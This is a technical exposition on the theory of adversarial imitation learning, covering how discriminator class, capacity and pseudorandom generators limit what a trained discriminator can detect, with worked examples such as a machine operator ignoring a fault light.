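A richer class F tightens the bound by lowering the reward's norm but loosens it by raising the estimation error. In the robot experiments, a penalty that pushed the discriminator's slope towards 1 worked best at moderate strength, with weights of 0.1 and 1 giving better imitators than 0 and 10. Removing layers from the discriminator, a change also supported by the theory, made no significant difference.

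The **optimisation error** is the amount by which the trained policy's distance on the samples exceeds that of the best available policy. It cannot be determined from a training run, because the theorem requires an upper bound on the distance and the trained discriminator's score gap gives only a lower bound.

The assumption of independent pairs is unrealistic because successive steps of one trajectory resemble each other. In *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead assume that the dependence between two steps of the demonstrator's behaviour fades exponentially with the time between them. Their bound counts each long block of steps as roughly one independent observation. If the dependence falls by about 10% per step, 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps count as roughly 1,000 independent pairs, not 100,000. Their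 assumption excludes environments with permanent breakdowns.

Chen and colleagues measure success by the largest difference in long-run average reward between the expert and the imitator over a class R of reward functions, which is the integral probability metric with F = R. They prove that the imitator's true distance is close to the smallest achievable one. This limits the reward gap if the real reward belongs to R; otherwise, a limit again requires a bound in the variation norm, which their theorem does not include.

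### Harmful events that some discriminator recognises

Let H be the set of state-action pairs in which some harm occurs, and let h be the function that is 1 on H and 0 elsewhere. If h belongs to F, its norm is at most 1, and the span inequality becomes

|p(H) − q(H)| ≤ d_F(p, q).

The share of steps in which the imitator causes the harm differs from the demonstrator's share by at most the distance. This holds if some setting of the discriminator's weights would detect the harm from the discriminator's input, even if nobody thought of the harm beforehand or knows which weights would detect it. This is the main attraction of a rich class of discriminators for safety. However, the result does not guarantee any improvement on the demonstrator. If the demonstrator causes the harm in 2% of its steps, a perfect imitator does too.

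Even a small share of harmful steps can make harm likely over a whole task. In a task of T steps, the probability that the imitator causes the harm at least once is at most T · (p(H) + d_F). In a 100-step shift, a distance of 0.01 permits one harmful step on average, even if the demonstrator never causes any. With the same demonstrator, guaranteeing that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 shifts requires a distance below 0.00001. The fault-light example reaches the bound on the probability of harm exactly if F contains "light on and machine running", since the distance is then 0.00005 and the harm occurs in 1 shift in 200.

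A smooth discriminator cannot equal the sharp function h, but it can still limit the harm from above. Take a function f between 0 and 1 that equals 1 wherever the car touches the kerb and falls to 0 at a distance of 10 centimetres. Then

q(touching) ≤ E_q[f] ≤ E_p[f] + ‖f‖_F · d_F ≤ p(within 10 cm) + ‖f‖_F · d_F.

If the demonstrator always stays 30 centimetres from the kerb, the first term on the right is zero and the guarantee is nearly as good as with an exact recogniser. The guarantee is weak if the demonstrator often drives 5 centimetres from the kerb, even without touching it. A narrower margin would help in that case, but it needs a steeper function, which typically has a larger norm.

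### The light and the pause

The guarantee fails when no function in the span represents the harm. In the machine operator example, the operator pauses the machine exactly when the fault light is on, in 1 step out of 20,000. This time, each discriminator depends on either the light or the action, but not both. The class F contains every such function with scores from 0 to 1. A list of hand-made features that includes "share of time with the light on" and "share of time paused" might produce such a class.

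An imitator that ignores the light and pauses at random in 1 step out of 20,000 has the following occupancy measure.

| Light and action | Demonstrator | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| On, pause | 0.00005 | 0.0000000025 |
| On, carry on | 0 | 0.0000499975 |
| Off, pause | 0 | 0.0000499975 |
| Off, carry on | 0.99995 | 0.9999000025 |

Adding the first two rows gives the same frequency for the light under both policies, and adding the first and third gives the same frequency for pauses. Every function in F therefore has the same average under both policies, and the distance is exactly 0. In 10,000 shifts, the fault light comes on about 50 times, and the imitator almost certainly never pauses the machine when it does, although it makes about 50 pointless pauses at other times.

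The cost "light on and machine not paused" is outside the span. Every function in the span has the form a(light) + b(action), so its values at "on, pause" and "off, carry on" have the same sum as its values at "on, carry on" and "off, pause". For this cost, the first sum is 0 and the second is 1. The cost therefore has infinite variation norm, and the value-gap theorem does not apply to it.

The inequality for approximations does apply, but it gives only a weak guarantee. The two totals differ by 1 and together cover four combinations, so any function in the span is wrong by at least 1/4 on one of them, and the best function has a maximum error of exactly 1/4. At distance 0 the bound is therefore 2 · 1/4 = 1/2. No smaller bound would hold, because if the light were on half the time, an imitator that paused exactly when the light was off would also have distance 0 and would incur the cost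 in half of all steps.

Adding a single neuron to the discriminator class fixes the example. The neuron takes both inputs and detects when the light is on and the machine is running, which makes the cost's norm 1. This fix is easy because the cost is known in this example. When nobody has identified the harm, a designer can only add more functions to the class and hope that it includes the right combination of inputs.

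### Sample sizes in recent theory

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly asked how much data adversarial imitation needs. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains the policy against an adversarially chosen reward. They scale rewards so that no trajectory earns more than 1 in total. To bring the value gap below ε, the number of demonstrated trajectories needs to grow like

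(variance of the demonstrator's return) / ε² + 1/ε,

with both terms multiplied by the logarithm of the size of the reward class R. The name "second-order" refers to the variance. For ε = 0.01, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives 2,600 trajectories at the largest possible variance of 0.25, but only 200 at a variance of 0.01. For a family of hard tasks, they also proved that every imitation algorithm needs a number of demonstrations that grows like the variance divided by ε², so the dependence on ε and on the variance cannot be better in general.

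The size of the reward class R affects how many demonstrations adversarial imitation needs. According to Li and colleagues, it needs fewer than cloning when R is small and highly structured. If R contains a single reward, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations. The imitator would then resemble the demonstrator only in how much of that reward it earned. Cloning has the advantage when the demonstrator follows a simple deterministic policy in a very random environment.

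In their experiments with 64 demonstrated trajectories, the new algorithm scored 5,816 on the simulated humanoid, compared with 1,614 for GAIL, 343 for cloning and 5,885 for the demonstrator. These scores, too, measure only the total reward under the task's own reward function.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain a faster rate by penalising large rewards and policies that move away from a fixed reference policy. With N demonstrated trajectories and K practice episodes, the error shrinks like 1/N + 1/K, even if the demonstrator acts at random. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes ten times the data, compared with a hundred times at an inverse-square-root rate.

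The fast rate applies to the penalised objective, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it does not carry over directly to the plain value gap. Their definitions show what the conversion costs. If the penalised error is ε, then for every reward in R,

value gap ≤ ε + αH/2 + τ · KL,

where H is the number of steps, α and τ are the weights of the two penalties, and KL is the divergence of the demonstrator's action choices from the reference policy, summed over an episode. The last two terms do not shrink with more data. With 100 steps and α = 0.1, the reward penalty can account for 5 points of return when each step earns between −1 and 1. One could make α as small as ε/H, but the required number of demonstrations contains the factor 1/(αε), so it would grow like 1/ε² again.

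Both results still measure success against a chosen reward class. Li and colleagues take the largest value gap over R and assume the true reward is in R. Zhou and colleagues also take the worst case over R, after subtracting the penalties. Their survey of earlier work includes a 2026 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that uses a different criterion, bounding a KL divergence between trajectories for linear reward classes. For the two value-gap results, faster rates mean an imitator matches the rewards in R with less data. If R contains only functions of the light and functions of the pause, the operator's imitator with its random pauses already has a value gap of zero for every reward in R, and more demonstrations would not change that.

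## Why too few parameters leave large differences undetected

In the operator example, the discriminators failed to detect the harm because none of them combined the light with the pause. Even a discriminator that receives every input and combines them freely can fail to detect large differences if it has few parameters compared with the variety of the demonstrator's behaviour. Arora and colleagues proved this in 2017 for generative adversarial networks (GANs), the image generators that GAIL's training loop comes from. Their argument holds for any kind of outcome, whether an image, a state-action pair or a whole trajectory.

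### What a sample reveals about Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distance

Training uses only a sample of m outcomes from the demonstrator's behaviour, so it works with the empirical distribution, which gives each sampled outcome probability 1/m. Arora and colleagues say that a distance generalises if its value between two empirical distributions is close to its value between the distributions the samples came from.

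Jensen–Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance fail this test when outcomes have many dimensions. Let μ be a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in d dimensions, with variance 1/d in each. When d is large, nearly every draw from μ has length close to 1, and two independent draws are almost at right angles, so they are about 1.41 apart. Unless m grows exponentially with d, a new draw is almost certain to be at least 1.2 from all m earlier draws. Turning μ into the empirical distribution of those m draws means moving nearly all the probability at least that far, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at least 1.1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is log 2, its maximum, because the empirical distribution puts all its probability on m points to which μ gives probability zero.

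Two separate samples from μ are also more than 1 apart in Wasserstein distance, so even a perfect imitator would look bad. An imitator that only copied the m recorded outcomes would appear perfect, although its true distance from the demonstrator is at least 1.1. Adding a little random noise to both samples does not help, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them stays above log 2 − 1/m.

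### Why neural-net distance generalises

Arora and colleagues proved that neural-net distance does generalise. Suppose the discriminator has p parameters, and φ(D), the transformed score that enters the training objective, lies between −Δ and Δ. Let L limit how fast the score can change as the parameters change, and let L_φ be the largest slope of φ. For some constant c, it is enough to have

m ≥ c · p · Δ² · log(L · L_φ · p/ε) / ε²

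independent samples from each distribution. With probability at least 1 − e^(−p), the distance between the samples is then within ε of the true distance. The proof has four steps.

1. Take a single discriminator. The probability that its average over m samples misses the true average by more than ε/4 is at most 2 · exp(−ε²m/(2Δ²)).
2. Lay a grid over the parameter settings, fine enough that every setting lies very near a grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points is at most a constant times p · log(L · L_φ · p/ε).
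3. Add up the failure probabilities for all the grid points. With m as large as the theorem requires, the total is below e^(−p), so every discriminator on the grid is accurate at once.
4. Any other discriminator gives almost the same scores as its nearest grid point, which adds at most ε/4 to the error. The error is then at most ε/2 for each distribution and ε for the two together.

The formula does not depend on the number of possible outcomes. The guarantee also holds when the same recordings are reused, because step 3 covers every discriminator before training starts and each version of the imitator generates new samples. It holds for up to about e^p rounds of training.

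### How few outcomes can fool a discriminator

The theorem implies that if m samples are enough to make every discriminator's average accurate, no discriminator can separate the demonstrator from the empirical distribution of those m samples by more than ε. A discriminator with p parameters therefore cannot distinguish a demonstrator with unlimited variety from some imitator whose support (the set of outcomes it can produce) contains only about p/ε² outcomes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

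For p = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million. Of the omitted factors, log(p/ε) alone is about 16 and would raise the figure to about 1.6 billion. The theorem does not give the value of c.

Counting the discriminators directly avoids the unknown constant. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, the class contains at most 2^32,000,000 different discriminators. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, gives a probability of at most 2 · exp(−2mε²) that a discriminator's average score on m sampled outcomes differs from its true average by more than ε. Summed over the whole class, this bound falls below 1 when m reaches about 1.1 billion, so some collection of 1.1 billion outcomes matches the full distribution to within ε on every discriminator in the class.

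A shift with 100 independent yes-or-no events, each equally likely to go either way, has about 1.3 · 10³⁰ possible trajectories. An imitator limited to 1.1 billion of them covers only about one in 10²¹. Its total variation distance from the demonstrator is almost exactly 1, but the neural-net distance is at most 0.1.

More recordings do not change this, because the limit comes from the discriminator's number of parameters. The count is also only an upper limit on how many outcomes an imitator needs to go undetected. A given discriminator may miss an imitator with far fewer, and the result does not guarantee that it would detect one that produces only 100,000 distinct outcomes.

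### The capacity dilemma

A larger discriminator may detect more of these differences, but it also increases the estimation error from the previous section, so it needs more data. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019) call this a dilemma in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, because powerful discriminators overfit and weak ones miss a loss of variety.

With more than p/ε² recordings, the discriminator's measurements are reliable, but an imitator that only reproduced the recordings would score almost as well as a perfect one. The theorem no longer rules out overfitting when there are fewer recordings than that. Both thresholds are proportional to p, so a discriminator with ten times as many parameters raises them tenfold.

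Researchers disagree about whether a network can at least expose copying of the training data. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, found that copying the training set beats the best image generators on many standard measures. They recommended neural-net divergence, which scores a generator by how well a newly trained network can separate its output from real data, and reported that copying cannot win on this measure. But *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) lists it among the measures that memorisation can defeat. The argument of Arora and colleagues settles the question for very large training sets, because a network with p parameters cannot expose copying from a set of many more than p/ε² examples. For smaller sets, the answer depends on the network and the data.

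### The birthday-paradox experiments

The theorem shows that a distribution with small support can fool the discriminator, but not that training produces one. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for such distributions in the image generators of the time. Their test relies on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although the year has 365 days. In general, a sample of about √N draws from N equally likely outcomes is likely to contain a repeat.

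The experimenters drew a batch of s images from a generator, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any pair looked like the same image. They repeated this with new batches. If batches of size s contained a duplicate at least half the time, they estimated the generator's support at about s² images.

They tested three models on CelebA, a dataset of over 200,000 celebrity photographs: a standard convolutional GAN (DCGAN), a mixture of three DCGANs, and ALI, which also trains a network to map images back to the generator's random inputs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 6,000 small pictures each, they tested Stacked GAN one class at a time.

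| Generator and subject | Batch size at which duplicates appeared | Implied support |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| Mixture of three DCGANs, faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | 500 | 250,000 |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
| Stacked GAN, horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cats, trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
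| Stacked GAN, automobiles, frogs | 50 | 2,500 |

Squaring the batch size gives a rough estimate of the number of distinct images. If N images are equally likely, the chance of a duplicate in a batch of s is about 1 − exp(−s²/(2N)), which reaches one half at N = s²/1.39. A batch of 400 with a one-half chance of a duplicate therefore implies about 115,000 distinct faces.

The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generators had lost variety without copying the training images. In what they called a crude first test, Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes, the largest about 64 times the smallest. The estimated support grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as expected if p/ε² were the limit.

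### Limits of the test and later measurements

The duplicate rate depends on both the size of a generator's support and how evenly the generator spreads probability across it. If one image has a probability of 10%, a batch of 20 will probably contain it at least twice, even if the generator can produce billions of others. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is also a failure of training.

The test also needs images sharp enough for a person to compare, so it did not work on variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator, whose faces were too blurred. The standard for real faces was everyday experience, in which people know several thousand others and the only lookalikes are twins. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, add that relying on human judges makes the test hard to use on a large scale, and that the test does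 not measure how well a generator captures the true distribution.

Later researchers automated the comparison of faces. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used a face-recognition network to select candidate pairs and found duplicates in batches of 250, which implies that its generator could produce about 60,000 distinct faces, three times the size of the training set. *An Assessment of GANs for Identity-related Applications* (Marriott, Madiouni and colleagues, 2020) set a face-recognition threshold at which 1 in 10,000 pairs of real photographs matched. Among faces from StyleGAN, a leading generator of the time, about 8 in 10,000 pairs matched, even at its most varied setting. By this measure, StyleGAN covered 12% of the real range of identities. A looser threshold gave 22%, so the estimate depends heavily on the threshold. The generated faces resembled the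 training photographs no more than those photographs resembled one another.

Automatic measures have been slow to improve. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of realism and diversity measures on artificial data with known faults, including missing kinds of outcome, and every measure failed many of the checks.

### Weak discriminators or poor optimisation

Bai and colleagues doubt that weak discriminators explain the lack of variety in real experiments. They point out that a well-trained discriminator can often still tell a finished GAN's output from real data. In those cases, training never made the neural-net distance small. They also argue that a discriminator only has to recognise the distributions with small support that its generator can produce, rather than every possible one.

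They ran experiments on data from a circle and a spiral, for which they could compute the Wasserstein distance directly. They measured the neural-net distance with a separate discriminator trained from scratch, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The two distances rose and fell together during training, and the finished generators produced samples very close to the true curves. These results support their view for two-dimensional data, where small networks are powerful, but are weak evidence about photographs or robot trajectories.

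*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) gives stronger support by showing that training can get stuck even if the discriminator can be any continuous function. Suppose the data consist of two points, x₁ and x₂, and the generator is trained to lower the loss by freely moving two points of its own.

| Position of the two generated points | Loss |
|---|---|
| One on x₁, one on x₂ | −0.693 |
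| Both on x₁ | −0.477 |
| One on x₁, the other on neither data point | −0.347 |
| Neither on a data point | 0 |

A generator with both points on x₁ misses half the data. Moving one point towards x₂ raises the loss from −0.477 to −0.347, and the loss stays higher until the point reaches x₂ exactly, so small steps that each lower the loss leave the generator trapped. This is mode dropping, the failure to produce some kinds of outcome that the target produces. With n data points there are nⁿ − n! such traps, or nearly 10 billion for n = 10. Sun and colleagues proved that the traps disappear if the loss compares each generated point with a real one instead of scoring it alone.

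In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues compared the two losses on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, using the same small networks and the same penalties on the discriminator's slope. The generator recovered 693 kinds with the ordinary loss and all 1,000 with the paired loss. The discriminator was the same size in both runs, so its size cannot explain the 307 missing kinds. But *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) reports that R3GAN, the generator Huang and colleagues built with the paired loss, still turned many different random inputs into overlapping outputs in two toy examples.

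The support sizes are also evidence for Bai and colleagues' explanation. The theorem guarantees that a discriminator with a million parameters is fooled only when the support has at least 100 million outcomes, whereas the duplicates among DCGAN's CelebA samples suggested a support of 160,000. Much of the loss of diversity therefore probably came from optimisation. The experiment with eight discriminator sizes shows that capacity mattered too, but a larger discriminator may also give the generator better gradients, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of capacity from that of optimisation.

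A new discriminator of the same size, trained to convergence on the finished policy, should detect the difference if the original missed it because of poor optimisation. It will not if the cause is too little capacity, and for some distributions even a far larger network would fail for computational reasons.

### An imitator that replays its demonstrator

An imitator with a small support is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose an imitator stores 100 million trajectories drawn at random from the demonstrator's behaviour, and in each episode picks one at random and reproduces it exactly, including everything that happens in the environment. If the demonstrator's behaviour is as varied as the shift with 100 yes-or-no events, the total variation distance between the two is within 10⁻²² of 1. This is because the imitator's trajectory is always in the stock, while the demonstrator's almost never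 is.

Yet the imitator does nothing that the demonstrator has not done. If the demonstrator causes an accident in one episode in a million, the stock contains about 100 accidents, give or take 10, so the imitator's accident rate is nearly the same. If an accident happens once in 10 billion episodes, the stock probably contains none. There is about a 1% chance that it contains one, and in that case the imitator would cause such an accident 100 times as often as the demonstrator does. Averaged over all the stocks one might draw, the imitator's accident rate equals the demonstrator's.

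The imitator in the fault-light example had a total variation distance of only 0.005, but it kept the machine running every time the light came on. Total variation distance ranks these two imitators in the wrong order for safety because it doesn't reflect which behaviour is missing. A random stock thins out all behaviour evenly, while the fault-light imitator lost one response completely. A small neural-net distance allows either kind of loss, because dropping everything the demonstrator does in a given 0.5% of episodes changes no average score by more than 0.005. Those episodes may be the ones in which the demonstrator acts cautiously.

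Pure replay is impossible in a random environment because an imitator controls only its own actions. The machine operator's imitator could replay its actions from a recorded shift, but the fault light would not come on at the recorded moment. When the light did come on, the recording would have a pause at that step only about 1 time in 20,000. The imitator would therefore pause at random, like the one in the previous section.

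Atari games show how much replay depends on a predictable environment. In the standard simulator, the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, a program that searches for high-scoring sequences and replays the best one it has found. On the game Asterix it scored 6,909, compared with 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that chooses actions from the screen. The experimenters then made the simulator repeat the previous action instead of the new one 25% of the time. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN still scored 3,123.

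Randomness in the environment also limits how far the result about small supports carries over from images to imitation. A GAN can put all its probability on a fixed set of images, but a policy cannot keep to a fixed set of trajectories if the environment keeps producing new situations. The imitator therefore has to act in states that no recording contains. It can still lose variety in its responses, for example by learning only one of the two ways the demonstrator handles a fault.

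## Why even very large discriminator networks can be fooled

A discriminator with too few parameters can fail to detect an imitator that produces only a limited set of outcomes, though a larger discriminator might detect it. Other imitators would probably fool any discriminator that a computer could run. The evidence comes from cryptography, where the central tool is a short program whose output looks random.

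### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program G that turns a random seed of m bits into a longer string of d bits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines its stretch as d − m. A test, or distinguisher, is a program that reads a d-bit string and returns yes or no. G is secure if every efficient test returns yes almost equally often on G's outputs and on strings of d fair coin flips.

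*Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions* (2026) gives the usual formal version. A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning at most mᶜ steps for some fixed c. A difference in yes-rates is negligible if, for every c, it falls below 1/mᶜ once the seed is long enough. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible difference in yes-rates between them. Equivalently, the integral probability metric between them is negligible, with F as the set of all efficient tests.

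The total variation distance is nevertheless almost as large as it can be. There are 2ᵐ seeds, so G can produce at most 2ᵐ of the 2ᵈ possible strings. The event "G can produce this string" has probability 1 for G's outputs and at most 2^(m−d) for coin flips. Hence

TV ≥ 1 − 2^(m−d).

One extra bit makes the distance at least 1/2, and with m = 50 and d = 200 it is within 10⁻⁴⁵ of 1. A test can recognise the event by trying every seed, but with a 256-bit seed that takes about 10⁷⁷ runs of G. There may be faster attacks on a secure generator, but none runs in polynomial time.

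Ordinary software has the same property, and few engineers would call it a fault. Suppose an imitator makes 100 independent yes-or-no choices per episode using a random number generator with a 64-bit seed. It can produce at most 2⁶⁴ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so its total variation distance from real coin flips is within 10⁻¹⁰ of 1.

### A simple generator that no feasible network detects

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* that, if local pseudorandom generators exist, a generator network of moderate size can fool every discriminator of moderate size without being close to its target in Wasserstein distance. This holds even though the generator's size limits what it can do and the discriminators may be much larger. A local pseudorandom generator turns an m-bit seed into at least mᶜ bits for some c > 1,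 and each output bit depends on at most k seed bits for some fixed k.

Under this assumption, for any "diverse" target distribution that a constant-depth network can produce from uniform random numbers, and for every large enough m, there is a generator network with three properties.

- It has constant depth and polynomial size, and its seed is m Gaussian random numbers.
- No discriminator made of rectified neurons with polynomial size, depth and slope gives it an average score that differs from the target's by more than a negligible amount.
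- Its Wasserstein distance from the target stays above a fixed positive constant.

The result concerns the true distributions, so more training data would not help. A discriminator of exponential size would detect the difference, because a network that large can approximate every function with slope at most 1.

A distribution is (N, β)-diverse if every distribution confined to N points is at least β away from it in Wasserstein distance. The theorem needs this for N = 2ᵐ. The uniform distribution on a 200-dimensional cube is diverse with β = 1/2 for N up to about 10¹⁰⁴, which allows seeds of up to 346 bits. Chen and colleagues expect any realistic distribution of images to be diverse. Behaviour is less certain to be. For example, the behaviour of a machine operator who always does one of ten things is not diverse, and a generator with a short seed could copy it closely.

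### How the construction works

1. Start with a local generator on bits. Since each output bit depends on only k seed bits, a network with k layers can compute it, and that network's size does not grow with m. Other generators would not do, because a network that copies a deep circuit can have a slope exponential in its depth. The generator would then come from a richer class than the discriminators.
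2. Suppose some discriminator network gave the generated bits and real coin flips noticeably different average scores. Comparing its score with a suitable threshold would turn it into a yes-or-no test. A circuit of polynomial size could run that test, which would break the local generator and contradict the assumption.
3. Read each block of bits as a binary fraction between 0 and 1, and feed the fractions into the network that defines the target. This does not help a discriminator. Any discriminator that reads the final output forms, together with the target network, one larger network that reads the bits, and by step 2 that network fails too.
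4. Replace each seed bit with a Gaussian number and a steep ramp that turns it into −1 or +1. The ramp gives an intermediate value only when the number is very close to zero, which is rare.

If the seed is m random bits, the generator has at most 2ᵐ outputs, and a diverse target distribution is far from any distribution on so few points. Replacing the bits with Gaussian numbers changes the output distribution only slightly.

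### The experiment with Goldreich's generator

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a generator proposed by the cryptographer Oded Goldreich. It computes each output bit by applying the same small formula to a different random selection of seed bits. The selections are public and only the seed is secret. Their version had 50 seed bits and 200 output bits, and its formula took the exclusive-or of three seed bits and the AND of two others. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 neurons, to separate the outputs from coin flips. The test loss of all four stayed above that of a discriminator that always answers 1/2.

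The two distributions really are far apart. At least about 98% of all 200-bit strings differ from every possible output in more than 40 positions.

But this small version is not secure. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) cites a 2018 attack on Goldreich's generator that takes less than exponential time, but here it is enough to guess the values of ten seed bits. If an output's AND includes a guessed bit, the AND becomes either 0 or a copy of its other bit, so the output becomes an exclusive-or of seed bits, which is a linear equation. This gives about 73 linear equations from the 200 outputs, with 40 unknown bits. If the string came from the generator, the equations have a solution when the guess is correct. For a string of coin flips, the chance of a solution is at most 1 in 2³³ per guess. Across all 1,024 guesses, the test wrongly accepts a coin-flip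 string about once in 8 million, and a laptop can run it in about a second.

A network with a few million neurons could carry out this test, though gradient training might never find the weights. The experiment is therefore evidence about what small trained networks fail to detect, but only weak evidence about the theorem, which concerns long seeds. The guessing attack becomes much harder as the seed grows. With 10,000 seed bits and an output lengthened to the same power of m, the attack requires guessing about 190 bits, and 2¹⁹⁰ guesses are far too many to be feasible.

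### Whether local generators exist

Nobody has proved that a secure pseudorandom generator exists. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Checking that a seed produces a given string is easy, so if P equalled NP, a test could find the seed quickly and no generator would be secure. After a week of AI-generated proofs in complexity theory, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. That proof alone would not show that secure generators exist, because they must be hard to break for typical seeds and not just in the worst case.

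The evidence that Goldreich's generator is secure comes from failed attacks. Chen and colleagues list several broad families of algorithms that provably cannot break it, including linear-algebraic tests, one kind of backtracking search and the sum-of-squares method. These results don't rule out attacks by other algorithms, as *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) points out for sum-of-squares bounds on a related problem.

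Three developments in 2026 bear on the assumption. In October, OpenAI published a faster algorithm for k-SAT, the problem of satisfying many constraints that each involve k yes-or-no variables. The algorithm refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which conjectured that such problems need exponential time. In a local generator, each output bit is a constraint on k seed bits, so the algorithm can also decide whether any seed produces a given string. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as about 2^(m · log log m / √(log m)), leaving out constants. This is less than exponential but grows faster than any polynomial, so the assumption stands. Cryptographers already had attacks on local generators that run in less than exponential time.

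The second result is closer to the assumption. Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch*, broke a version of Goldreich's generator in polynomial time, using a construction found by an OpenAI model. In this version, each output is the exclusive-or of half its chosen seed bits, combined with the majority vote of the other half. Other cryptographers had conjectured that it was secure whenever every small group of outputs drew on almost entirely different seed bits. Hair and Sahai built selections of seed bits that meet this condition but are easy to break. Their attack exploits the way they chose these selections, and they still conjecture that random selections are secure. Chen and colleagues' theorem still holds because it needs only one secure local family, but meeting this condition is no longer a general reason to trust such generators.

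In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The announcement is a reason to be less confident in hardness assumptions that rest on decades of failed attacks by humans. It is not direct evidence against local generators, because internet traffic does not depend on them.

Chen and colleagues built the bad generator by hand. They consider it quite unlikely that ordinary GAN training would ever produce it, and nothing in the theorem suggests otherwise. If the assumption is true, the theorem shows that two distributions can be far apart even when no feasible discriminator can distinguish them. It does not estimate how often trained imitators are far from their demonstrators.

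### Why a proof without assumptions is hard

It would be better to prove directly that some generator fools all reasonable discriminators. The second theorem in Chen and colleagues shows why nobody has done this. Suppose someone constructed a generator that stretches m random numbers to slightly more than m · log m, and proved without assumptions that it fools constant-depth discriminators whose size is slightly more than linear in the output length. The proof would also show that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which is a long-standing open problem. TC⁰ circuits have constant depth and consist of threshold gates, which are similar to neurons. NC¹ circuits have logarithmic depth and consist of AND, OR and NOT gates.

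If a generator G fools every small circuit, then no small circuit can reliably decide whether G can produce a given string. Suppose the string is equally likely to be an output of G or a series of coin flips. The answer is almost always yes in the first case and no in the second, so a circuit that answers well also tells the two sources apart, which no small circuit can do here. A proof that G fools small circuits would therefore also prove that they cannot solve this specific problem, and complexity theorists have found such proofs extremely hard to obtain for threshold circuits.

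The AI-generated results of 2026 have not removed this obstacle. In November, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) still described proving superpolynomial lower bounds for depth-two threshold circuits as a major open problem. In the same month, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) proved that general Boolean circuits need more than a linear number of gates to solve a specific problem. However, constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can solve that problem, so the result does not separate TC⁰ from NC¹. Proofs without assumptions exist for weaker tests. *Exponential Correlation Bounds for Polynomials* (2026) constructs pseudorandom functions that fool constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and parity gates.

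### Models that pass every bounded test

There is also a positive side. However complicated the demonstrator is, some fairly simple description passes every test in a given class F. Let p be the demonstrator's distribution over records of n bits, and let the model q start as the uniform distribution. Suppose a test f in F answers yes more often on q than on p, by a margin α. Multiply q(x) by exp(−4α · f(x)) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This makes the records that f flagged less likely, and Hoeffding's lemma shows that KL(p ‖ q) falls by at least 2α². (If the margin goes the other way, use 1 − f.) The divergence starts at n · log 2 or less and cannot become negative, so after at most

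n · log 2 / (2ε²)

rounds, no test in F has a margin above ε. For n = 200 and ε = 0.1, that is fewer than 7,000 rounds, and the model is the uniform distribution reweighted by fewer than 7,000 tests. Using the model may be expensive, though, because the rescaling involves all 2ⁿ records.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses a step of this kind to prove a result about language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The distinguisher reads the beginning of a real document, followed by either the document's next k tokens or k tokens generated by the model. Its advantage is the difference between its yes-rates on the two kinds of continuation, averaged over all positions in the document.

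One can provably limit every distinguisher of bounded size and running time to an advantage of at most ε without training a discriminator. One picks a model size at random from a suitable range, finds the recurrent network of that size with the lowest next-token loss, and repeats this for a slightly larger size. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k), the smaller model meets the guarantee, because a distinguisher with a larger advantage could be used to reweight the model and lower the loss by more. The loss starts at a finite value, so only a limited number of sizes can show a drop of ε²/(4k) or more, and a random choice of the first size makes two sizes enough with probability at least 0.9.

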